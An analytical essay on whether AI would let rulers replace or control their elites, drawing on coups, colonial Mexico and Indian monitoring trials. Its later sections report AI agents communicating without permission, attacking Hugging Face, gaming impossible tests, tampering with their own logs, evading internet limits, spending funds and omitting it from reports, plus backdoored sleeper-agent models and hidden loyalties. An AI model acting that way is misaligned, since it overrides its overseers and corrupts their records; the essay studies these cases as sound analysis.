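The worst outcome for the ruler is that he cuts rents and the AI then fails without the insiders, for example because it relied on their records. He may not discover this until they have left. Insiders can also defect before he cuts their rents. A minister who expects software to replace him next year has a reason to defect this year, while he still has something to offer a challenger.

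However, AI could make some ministers more loyal. A new ruler could use the same system, so he too might see little reason to pay the minister well. If the minister's rent and the value of the job he could expect from a new ruler both fall to 15, he will leave only when the ruler's chance of falling exceeds 81%. This applies to people whose value comes from their office. A governor with a regional following would still be useful to a new ruler, and Reuter and Szakonyi found that this kind of insider was the most likely to leave.

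AI may also give a ruler new supporters who have fewer other options. Kaire points to China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads a commission that oversees AI, and the state promotes firms that follow Xi's priorities. People who owe their success to the ruler could give him another base of support and more freedom in dealing with the established elite. Kaire says it is too early to know how far this will go.

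The established elite may also want compensation. Kaire found that some dictators who opened up their economies repressed the opposition more, to reassure insiders who feared losing influence. A ruler whose use of AI cuts into his officials' income might do the same, to protect them from rivals outside the regime.

None of this helps much if the ruler loses his army. Software that issued permits and paid pensions would not have saved Hasina or Rajoelina once the soldiers stopped defending them. It might even make a coup more attractive, because plotters who seized a largely automated state might need far fewer officials to cooperate than Ghana's officers did. No ruler has yet automated enough of his government to show which effect would be larger.

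### Helping conspirators

The hardest part of organising a coup may be finding out who else would join. Each person a plotter approaches might report him. If he needs six recruits, and each has a 15% chance of reporting him, he has about a 38% chance of recruiting all six safely. If AI helped him choose people more carefully and cut the risk to 5% each, his chance would be about 74%. If AI instead did so much of the work that he needed only two recruits, his chance would be about 72%, even with the original risk of 15% each.

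A plotter has less data than the ruler, though, and can't safely consult an AI system that the government monitors. The ruler could also use AI to work out whom a plotter would approach. There seems to be no documented case of AI helping insiders organise a coup, so it is hard to say whether plotters or rulers would gain more from it.

Easier communication may matter less than it seems. According to PONARS Eurasia's summary of the United Russia study, mass media, including social media, did little to drive the defections. That finding is about voters in 2008–12, before language models. Generals can also usually reach each other already, and faster messages don't make the recipients more trustworthy.

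AI can also create doubt about whether the ruler is still in control. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. He looked stiff and strange in a video of his New Year speech, and some of his opponents said it was an AI deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the state radio station and said the speech had increased their doubts about his ability to govern. Later examinations of the video found no proof that it was fake. Loyal forces defeated the soldiers within hours, and Bongo stayed in power until August 2023, when the head of his presidential guard removed him.

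## Can elites block or capture the systems meant to replace them?

A ruler who decides to replace an elite still needs that elite until the replacement works. Chiefs have to keep collecting taxes while programmers build the new tax system, and the programmers may need the chiefs' records. The chiefs, whose position is under threat, can use that time to stop the ruler.

### When the Spanish Crown could replace its local elites

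In early colonial Mexico, Spain kept order through encomenderos, powerful local colonists with the right to take tribute and labour from particular villages. The Crown later wanted to replace them with corregidores, salaried officials who collected tribute for the royal treasury. But the encomenderos had their own militias and knew their districts, as Garfias and Sellars explain in a blog post, and the Crown relied on them to put down revolts.

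The Crown moved too early when it limited the encomenderos' authority through the New Laws of 1542. Encomenderos in Peru overthrew the colonial government and executed the viceroy, and Charles I backed away from his plan to phase out the encomienda (Garfias and Sellars 2017, *From Conquest to Centralization*). Resistance in Mexico was milder, but in 1545 one encomendero complained that merely announcing the limits had made the Indigenous population more insolent. He had an interest in saying so, but the Crown feared the same risk.

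Disease then weakened the encomenderos, which the New Laws had failed to do. Central Mexico lost around 90% of its Indigenous population in the first century of Spanish rule. This made a revolt less likely and left the encomenderos with less tribute to defend and less money to raise an army.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing a region's encomenderos would bring the Crown 200 in later revenue, and that a revolt would cost it 1,000. If the chance of a revolt is 30%, the expected loss is 300, so the Crown should leave them in place. An epidemic might halve the gain to 100 because fewer people are left to tax. But if it also cuts the chance of a revolt to 5%, the expected loss is only 50, and replacing them becomes worthwhile.

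To test this explanation, Garfias and Sellars compared districts at four dates between 1550 and 1645. When a district's population fell by roughly 60%, the share of its encomiendas (the encomenderos' holdings) that the Crown had taken over rose by 8.4 percentage points. A second estimate, which used only the population loss predicted by severe drought followed by rain, found an increase of 29 points. Those conditions encouraged a deadly disease that rodents probably carried. Both estimates show an increase, but they differ so much that its size is uncertain. In Yucatán, where the population stayed relatively dense and colonists had few other ways to make money, encomiendas survived well into the eighteenth century.

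In this case the Crown succeeded because its elites had become weaker, not because it had found a better substitute. The way it monitored silver production is closer to what AI might do. From the 1550s, refiners in Mexico used mercury to extract silver from ore. The Crown controlled the sale of mercury, so it could estimate how much silver a refiner should declare. According to PoliSciData's summary of a 2025 article by Garfias and Sellars, technology that made local revenue easier to observe led to more direct control over taxation and gave the Crown a reason to invest in still more information.

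Replacing local elites may also harm a ruler much later. In the second half of the eighteenth century the Crown centralised authority again and collected more revenue. These reforms worked at first, but *When State Building Backfires*, a post on the same blog, argues that they weakened the ties between the Crown, local elites and commoners. When later shocks tested those ties, the old order broke down, and Miguel Hidalgo's revolt began in 1810. In a working paper with the same title, Garfias and Sellars (2018) argue that peasant revolts were more likely to start and spread where the elite was divided, because divided elites were worse at keeping the peace. A ruler might therefore think he has safely replaced his local elites and learn only in a crisis how much they had done to keep order.

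### Attendance machines in Indian clinics

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on replacing ministers or generals, but economists have tested machines that take over part of a supervisor's job. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) studied nurses in Udaipur district in Rajasthan, India. An earlier survey had found that the district's small rural clinics were closed 56% of the time.

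A local charity, Seva Mandir, gave randomly chosen clinics a machine that stamped the date and time. The nurse had to use it to stamp a register three times a day on monitored days. A nurse who missed more than half of those days in a month would lose pay, and one who did it again would face suspension. The charity passed the records to the health administration, which was supposed to impose the penalties.

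In clinics with one nurse, the charity monitored attendance only on Mondays. Between May and October 2006, inspectors making surprise visits found the nurse present 59% of the time in monitored clinics and 30% in the others. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. Sabotage can't explain why attendance rose in the unmonitored clinics, by almost as much as it fell in the monitored ones. But the inspectors made only 71 Monday visits to the unmonitored clinics, so some of that rise may be chance.

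The registers give clearer evidence of sabotage. Nurses were attending less, but recorded absences did not increase. Instead, the registers showed more "exempt days", on which a nurse had official work elsewhere, and more broken machines. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. The number of official meetings hadn't risen, so the extra exemptions were mostly for village work that nobody could check. Local health officials could reject false exemptions but didn't, and they refused to show the researchers their own lists.

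Banerjee and colleagues think these officials couldn't openly refuse the scheme, because the head of the district had proposed it. The nurses also took their complaints to these officials. Granting exemptions satisfied the nurses and kept to the rules on paper, so the head of the district had no grounds to discipline anyone. Patients put little pressure on the officials either, because few people used the clinics, even while the nurses were turning up.

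A larger trial in the southern state of Karnataka used fingerprint readers that sent attendance data to the state capital every day. The state government had designed the system and hoped to expand it. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017) report in *The devil is in the details* that the government installed the readers in 140 of 322 health centres, chosen at random. Staff presence rose by 14.7%, and fewer babies had a low birth weight. But the gain in attendance came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians. The readers had no measurable effect on the attendance of doctors, who had been present only 36% of the time before the trial.

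Doctors were harder to discipline because they could earn more in private practice, and the government already had trouble filling its rural posts. It allowed doctors five exempt days a month and nurses two, and doctors' supervisors approved almost every request for more. In the bargaining model's terms, the government gave more to the staff who were hardest to replace.

Imposing a penalty also took much longer than recording an absence. Before anyone could deduct a doctor's accumulated leave, the doctor had the right to reply, and then two other offices had to process the request. Supervisors never seriously tried to impose penalties. After the official who had introduced the scheme left, his successors had other priorities. The government ended the programme after the evaluation, according to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*.

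Karnataka has kept trying to monitor attendance electronically. The trade publication HRKatha reports that a minister ordered biometric attendance at all the health department's hospitals and offices in 2022, and that the department switched to checking staff's locations by phone in August 2024. In February 2026 it announced facial recognition for government doctors. Annapurna (2026) reports in *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance* that there had been complaints of some doctors registering their attendance and then leaving. The new system is supposed to calculate pay directly from verified hours, which would remove some of the steps at which the earlier scheme stalled.

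Rural nurses and doctors are not elites who could bring down a ruler, and these machines were little more than clocks. We learn more from the trials about the officials in between, who could defeat a system without openly opposing it. A minister or governor would have many more ways to do the same.

### A payment system that survived

In Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, officials failed to stop a system that reduced their illegal income. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied new payment cards for pensions and for a programme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. Before the cards, local officials could report work that nobody had done and collect the wages. The new system had banks hire women in the villages to pay people, and a cardholder had to scan a fingerprint to get the money.

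The researchers randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received the system. After two years, only about half of payments in the subdistricts that went first used the cards. Still, leakage (the share of money that never reached the intended recipients) fell by 12.7 percentage points in the work programme, or 41%. That was worth about $38.5 million a year, compared with a cost of $4 million. In a non-randomised comparison, the reduction appeared only in households with cards, so the fingerprint check probably caused it.

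Local officials did resist, trying to influence who became a payment agent and to delay the project by reporting the problems it caused. Because state leaders heard far more bad stories than good ones, the government nearly scrapped the cards in 2013. Muralidharan and colleagues say it kept them partly because of their study's results and because about 90% of the recipients who had used the new system preferred it. That claim deserves some caution because they are describing their own study's influence, but the government did have evidence that hadn't come through the officials who were losing money.

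The cards had several advantages over the attendance machines. A successful fingerprint scan released the money at once, while a missing stamp led to a penalty only if a supervisor agreed. Senior officials also gave the cards more sustained support, and millions of people benefited from them directly. However, the state is relatively well run and had already solved many of the early problems in other districts. A government that heard only from its own officials might have cancelled the cards.

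### OGAS and Zero Trust

In the Soviet Union, ministries helped stop a national computer network before anyone built it. From the early 1960s, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted a system, later called OGAS, that would have connected a centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 terminals. Planners could have seen factory figures without relying on ministries' summaries.

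The Politburo considered the plan for a national network in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for a much smaller project. He had reportedly warned the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that the finance ministry would obstruct the network if a rival body, the Central Statistical Administration, controlled it. The Politburo postponed the network but let ministries develop their own computer systems, which left them in control of their information. Many of these systems could not exchange data.

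*How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters's history of the project, draws on Soviet archives and interviews, so the plan and its outcome are well documented. But the account of the Politburo meeting relies heavily on Glushkov's own recollections, and Garbuzov's threat is hearsay. Glushkov also expected the network to cost about 20 billion roubles over 15 years, which was a good reason to hesitate. Technical weakness is a less convincing explanation for the project's failure, since the Soviet military built computer networks.

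The evidence on Zero Trust, China's system for detecting corrupt officials, is much weaker. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that several places, including Mayang and Li counties in Hunan, had switched it off. An official in Ningxiang, where it was still running, said his office was under great pressure. The newspaper suggested that the authorities were worried about resistance from officials, but it relied partly on researchers it didn't name. There seems to be no independent confirmation of why the counties stopped using it. They may have had other reasons, since the system could flag an official without explaining why, and it was unclear whether the law allowed a computer to search restricted databases.

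### How elites resist, and when they fail

Elites can refuse to supply data, and this works best when the data exist only in their heads or their filing cabinets. A chief who knows which family has hidden its grain can say nothing. Refusal fails when elites can't do their own business without producing the data. Mexico's refiners could hide silver, but they had to get their mercury from the Crown, which gave it evidence of how much they refined. A Chinese firm that issues digital invoices through the tax authority's platform likewise gives the authority a record of its sales.

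Exemptions are harder to eliminate because some are justified. A nurse vaccinating children in a village can't stamp a register at her clinic. An AI agent could compare her claim with vaccine stocks or message the parents, which would make lying riskier. But the health administration in Udaipur had already received graphs showing exempt days were rising, so it didn't need better detection. Exemptions are less useful to elites when the penalty doesn't require a supervisor's consent, or when people who lose money notice and complain. The ruler must also be willing to lose staff who would rather leave than comply, as Karnataka's doctors might have done.

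If officials can't keep a system out, they may try to capture its operator, by choosing who runs it or bribing those who do. The suspicions about the agency that developed Diella show why this could be attractive. Andhra Pradesh barred relatives of village officials from becoming payment agents, and when some of the banks made little progress, the state gave their districts to others. Capture is therefore more likely to fail when the ruler can compare several operators and replace a bad one. A ruler who buys everything from one AI company would find it much harder to make those comparisons or switch operators.

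To strike first, as Peru's encomenderos did, elites need their own force and must act together before the replacement is ready. They are less likely to try if they have other ways to make money. In Mexico, the fall in population led to faster centralisation where encomenderos had profitable alternatives. A ruler might also try to hide what he is doing. Karnataka's officials had the fingerprint readers collect disease counts to make the devices look less like attendance machines, but staff still called the scheme "the Biometric Program".

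AI might shorten the dangerous period, because a ruler can install software much faster than Spain could train and post corregidores. But a sudden change would threaten many elites at once and give them a reason to act together. Muralidharan and colleagues suspect that the payment cards survived partly because they reduced corruption gradually, leaving local officials with some of their illegal income. A ruler could copy this by cutting elites' rents slowly. But the elites would have to trust his promise to stop before they had nothing left, and nobody could hold him to it once the software worked.

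## Would AI agents obey a ruler better than officials do?

A ruler who replaces officials with AI agents is still delegating work he can't fully monitor, so the principal-agent problem remains. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue that the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory apply to AI too. A government can't easily see how an AI system reached a decision, and the decision can differ from what the government wanted even though the system has no intentions. They add that governments often can't dictate terms to AI suppliers, and that a government whose own experts have left will find it hard to take the work back.

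### An official and an agent compared

An AI agent has no family to enrich, career to protect or province that would follow it into revolt, so it lacks an official's usual reasons for taking bribes or joining a plot. But training can leave it with tendencies nobody intended, such as finishing a task by any means available. A ruler can pay a greedy governor to behave because he knows roughly what the governor wants, but payment doesn't work on an agent, so he has to find the fault and correct it.

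Officials can also hide what they know. An AI agent can keep a record of everything it reads and does, often including the reasoning it writes out before acting. No ruler has had such a record from a minister. But the written reasoning may be incomplete, and nobody has time to read all of it.

AI agents don't fear prison. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that the law can't hold AI to account because sanctions can't deter it, and that authoritarian states face this problem as much as democracies do. The argument is legal theory without data, and it seems to underrate what a ruler can do. He can retrain an agent or switch it off, and he can punish the people who run it. Fear also has drawbacks for him, since it led Mao's officials to make up harvest figures.

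The biggest difference may be that agents can be copies of one another. Suppose a ruler has 100 district officials, each with a 5% chance of disobeying in a crisis (the numbers are invented). If they decide independently, about five will disobey, and he will almost never lose more than 15. If he replaces them with 100 copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that the crisis exposes a fault that makes it disobey, he has a 5% chance of losing all 100 and otherwise loses none. Anyone who secretly alters the model alters every copy, and a thief who copies it can study the ruler's whole administration.

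Copying also helps the ruler test an AI agent's loyalty. He could show one copy a thousand invented plots and see whether it reports them, which he could hardly do with a minister. But the test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### The Chancellor Trap

An agent could follow every order and still take over much of a ruler's power. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses three cases from Chinese history to argue that whoever filters the records and drafts the decisions gains the power to govern, even though the ruler still signs those decisions.

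In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and told the emperor it was a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials. Some said it was a horse, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said deer, and after that the officials were too frightened to contradict him.

The Tang emperors gave away control over which documents they saw. After a rebellion in the eighth century, they wanted to send orders to their commanders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others. They could then influence decisions without forging anything, for example by delaying a report of famine until after the emperor had approved a military campaign.

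The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself. By one often-quoted count, he then received 1,660 reports and petitions in eight days in 1384. Secretaries later began attaching a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could write a different one in red ink, but that meant working through the case himself, so he usually approved the draft.

Niu sees the same three problems in AI systems that agree with their users, choose which documents to show them and write fluent drafts that are tedious to check. The comparison is useful, but unlike Zhao Gao and the eunuchs, a program that ranks documents has no ambitions, so much of the power would probably go to the people who choose its settings. The Ming case also suggests that a ruler can take power back. Zhang Juzheng dominated the government as senior grand secretary in the 1570s, but after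 he died in 1582 the emperor disgraced him and seized his family's property. Taking power back from an AI system would be harder if nobody else could still do the work.

Niu's statistics can prove very little. They cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, or 80 country-years, and track whether a public database recorded any AI failure in a country each year. When a government's online services scored 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a recorded failure was about ten percentage points lower the following year. This result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method meets the threshold, but uses only six countries. Niu acknowledges that the data can't show whether better-run governments have fewer failures or hide them better. The data also include no dictatorships and don't measure what any leader knew.

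The remedies seem more useful than the statistics. Niu proposes that systems log which documents they left out and attach a counter-argument to every important draft. A ruler could also have people check a random sample of drafts. If a system slants 5% of its drafts, checking 20 gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one slanted draft. But if it slants only the 1% that concern a particular general, the chance is about 18%.

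### Telling the ruler what he wants to hear

In AI, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly.

In a 2025 study, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three leading models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58% of cases. Many of these changes were corrections, but in about 15% of all cases the models replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

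Developers can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. That August, the company reported that GPT-5 had reduced the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests from 14.5% to less than 6%. Newer models may flatter even less, but a ruler could easily undo the improvement. If he rejects systems that contradict him, his staff will choose or train one that doesn't. A flattering system would harm him more than a flattering minister does, because the same system might be advising every ministry.

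### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

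The agents' written reasoning was mostly about passing the test, not gaining power. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Their efforts didn't raise their scores, because they had misjudged how the scoring worked. China's local officials also cheated when Beijing gave them unrealistic grain targets. A ruler who sets impossible targets might therefore get false reports from agents too, even without frightening them.

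The agents also cooperated in ways that would worry a ruler. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Some noted that the attack was outside their instructions but joined it anyway. Anyone a human plotter approaches might report him, but this risk did little to stop hundreds of agents from working together.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in his summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But they tried to tamper with their own records, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A ruler who relied on those records to supervise his agents would need to store the records where the agents couldn't reach them.

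The warnings reached the people in charge too late, as they had with Khrushchev. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

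These were hacking tests, often with impossible tasks, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. The tests don't show how often an agent that processes pensions would disobey. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and later incidents

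In September OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it within its limits. This resembles the loyalty-competence trade-off with officials, although the model has no ambition to betray anyone.

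More capable models are not necessarily more obedient. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the already released GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. According to Mint, the institute said its tests did not attack any real systems.

In a further incident on 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, much sooner than in July, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but hadn't discovered until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

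Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. This is the case most like ordinary official corruption, though it involved little damage.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) adds that, by the state's count, only 27 of these cases were public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the claims. Comparing the agents with officials would require a rate of disobedience, which nobody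 can calculate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

### Models that refuse

Some developers train their models to disobey certain orders. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The rule applies even to requests from Anthropic. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is less explicit about coups, but its late-2025 version rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes.

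If these rules worked, a ruler couldn't bribe or threaten an AI administration into helping him. But he could split a purge into harmless-looking tasks, such as listing officers by home region and drafting retirement letters. He could also claim that a court had approved the purge. Anthropic's constitution also doesn't fully cover some models that the company trains for specialised uses.

Experiments suggest that language models may be more compliant than people. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people instruct either humans or language models to report results in tasks where cheating paid, such as reporting die rolls. The models were far more likely to follow instructions to cheat outright. Specific rules against cheating made them cheat less but usually didn't stop them entirely. Misreporting a die roll is much less serious than helping with a coup, and newer models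 may refuse more often. Even so, the danger for a ruler may be that his AI agents exceed his orders more often than they refuse them.

### Loyalties hidden by a builder

A model might also serve somebody other than the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the head of an AI company, or a few of its staff, could build in a loyalty that would stay hidden until it mattered. This could compromise more of the government than bribing a minister would, because it could affect every ministry that uses the model.

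Researchers have built simpler versions of this. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Carrying out a long political plot for a hidden master would require far more than reacting to a date, and no one has shown a model that could do it.

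Inspectors can sometimes find an AI model's hidden aims. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, four teams examined a model that researchers had given a hidden objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, did not. A ruler who rents a model over the internet has much the same access as the fourth team.

Outside inspection of AI models is still limited. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI is letting four research organisations study its internal models. One of the organisations will look for signs of sabotage, but it may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

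A ruler could also put a secret loyalty to himself in the AI assistants his ministers use. If the ministers suspected this, they would keep their plans, and perhaps their honest advice, from the assistants.

### Suppliers who can switch it off

A supplier that withdraws its AI agents can disrupt a government more than an official who resigns, because it can stop the work of a whole department. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that the military was using the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data elsewhere, so the cut-off may have done it little harm. An administration that depends on one supplier's agents could take much longer to move.

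The ruler can threaten to take his money elsewhere, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The threat works better if he has several suppliers and has kept enough experienced officials to run essential services while he switches. But he has to keep paying those officials, which reduces what he saves by using AI.

### A ruler who trains his own models

A ruler who trains his own models can leave out the rules about illegitimate power, and no foreign company can switch them off. He could also download a published model and train it further until it stops refusing. That is much cheaper, although any hidden behaviour the original developer built into it might remain.

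AI agents might disobey a ruler even if he owned them. OpenAI designed and trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and ran them on its own computers. A ruler with less experience than OpenAI would probably find such problems harder to detect, especially if his staff were afraid to report them.

The ruler would also need specialised chips, a lot of electricity and people who know how to train large models. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released its own large model, Falcon 180B, in 2023, but trained it on up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud. A ruler who buys the chips himself can keep using them after a quarrel with the seller, but he may not be able to buy the next generation. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

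The ruler's engineers would be few, hard to replace and able to alter every AI agent in his government. He could have rival teams inspect each other's work, but the inspectors would need similar skills and might have the same friends. The best engineers could also find work abroad. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not travel freely because its parent company was holding their passports.
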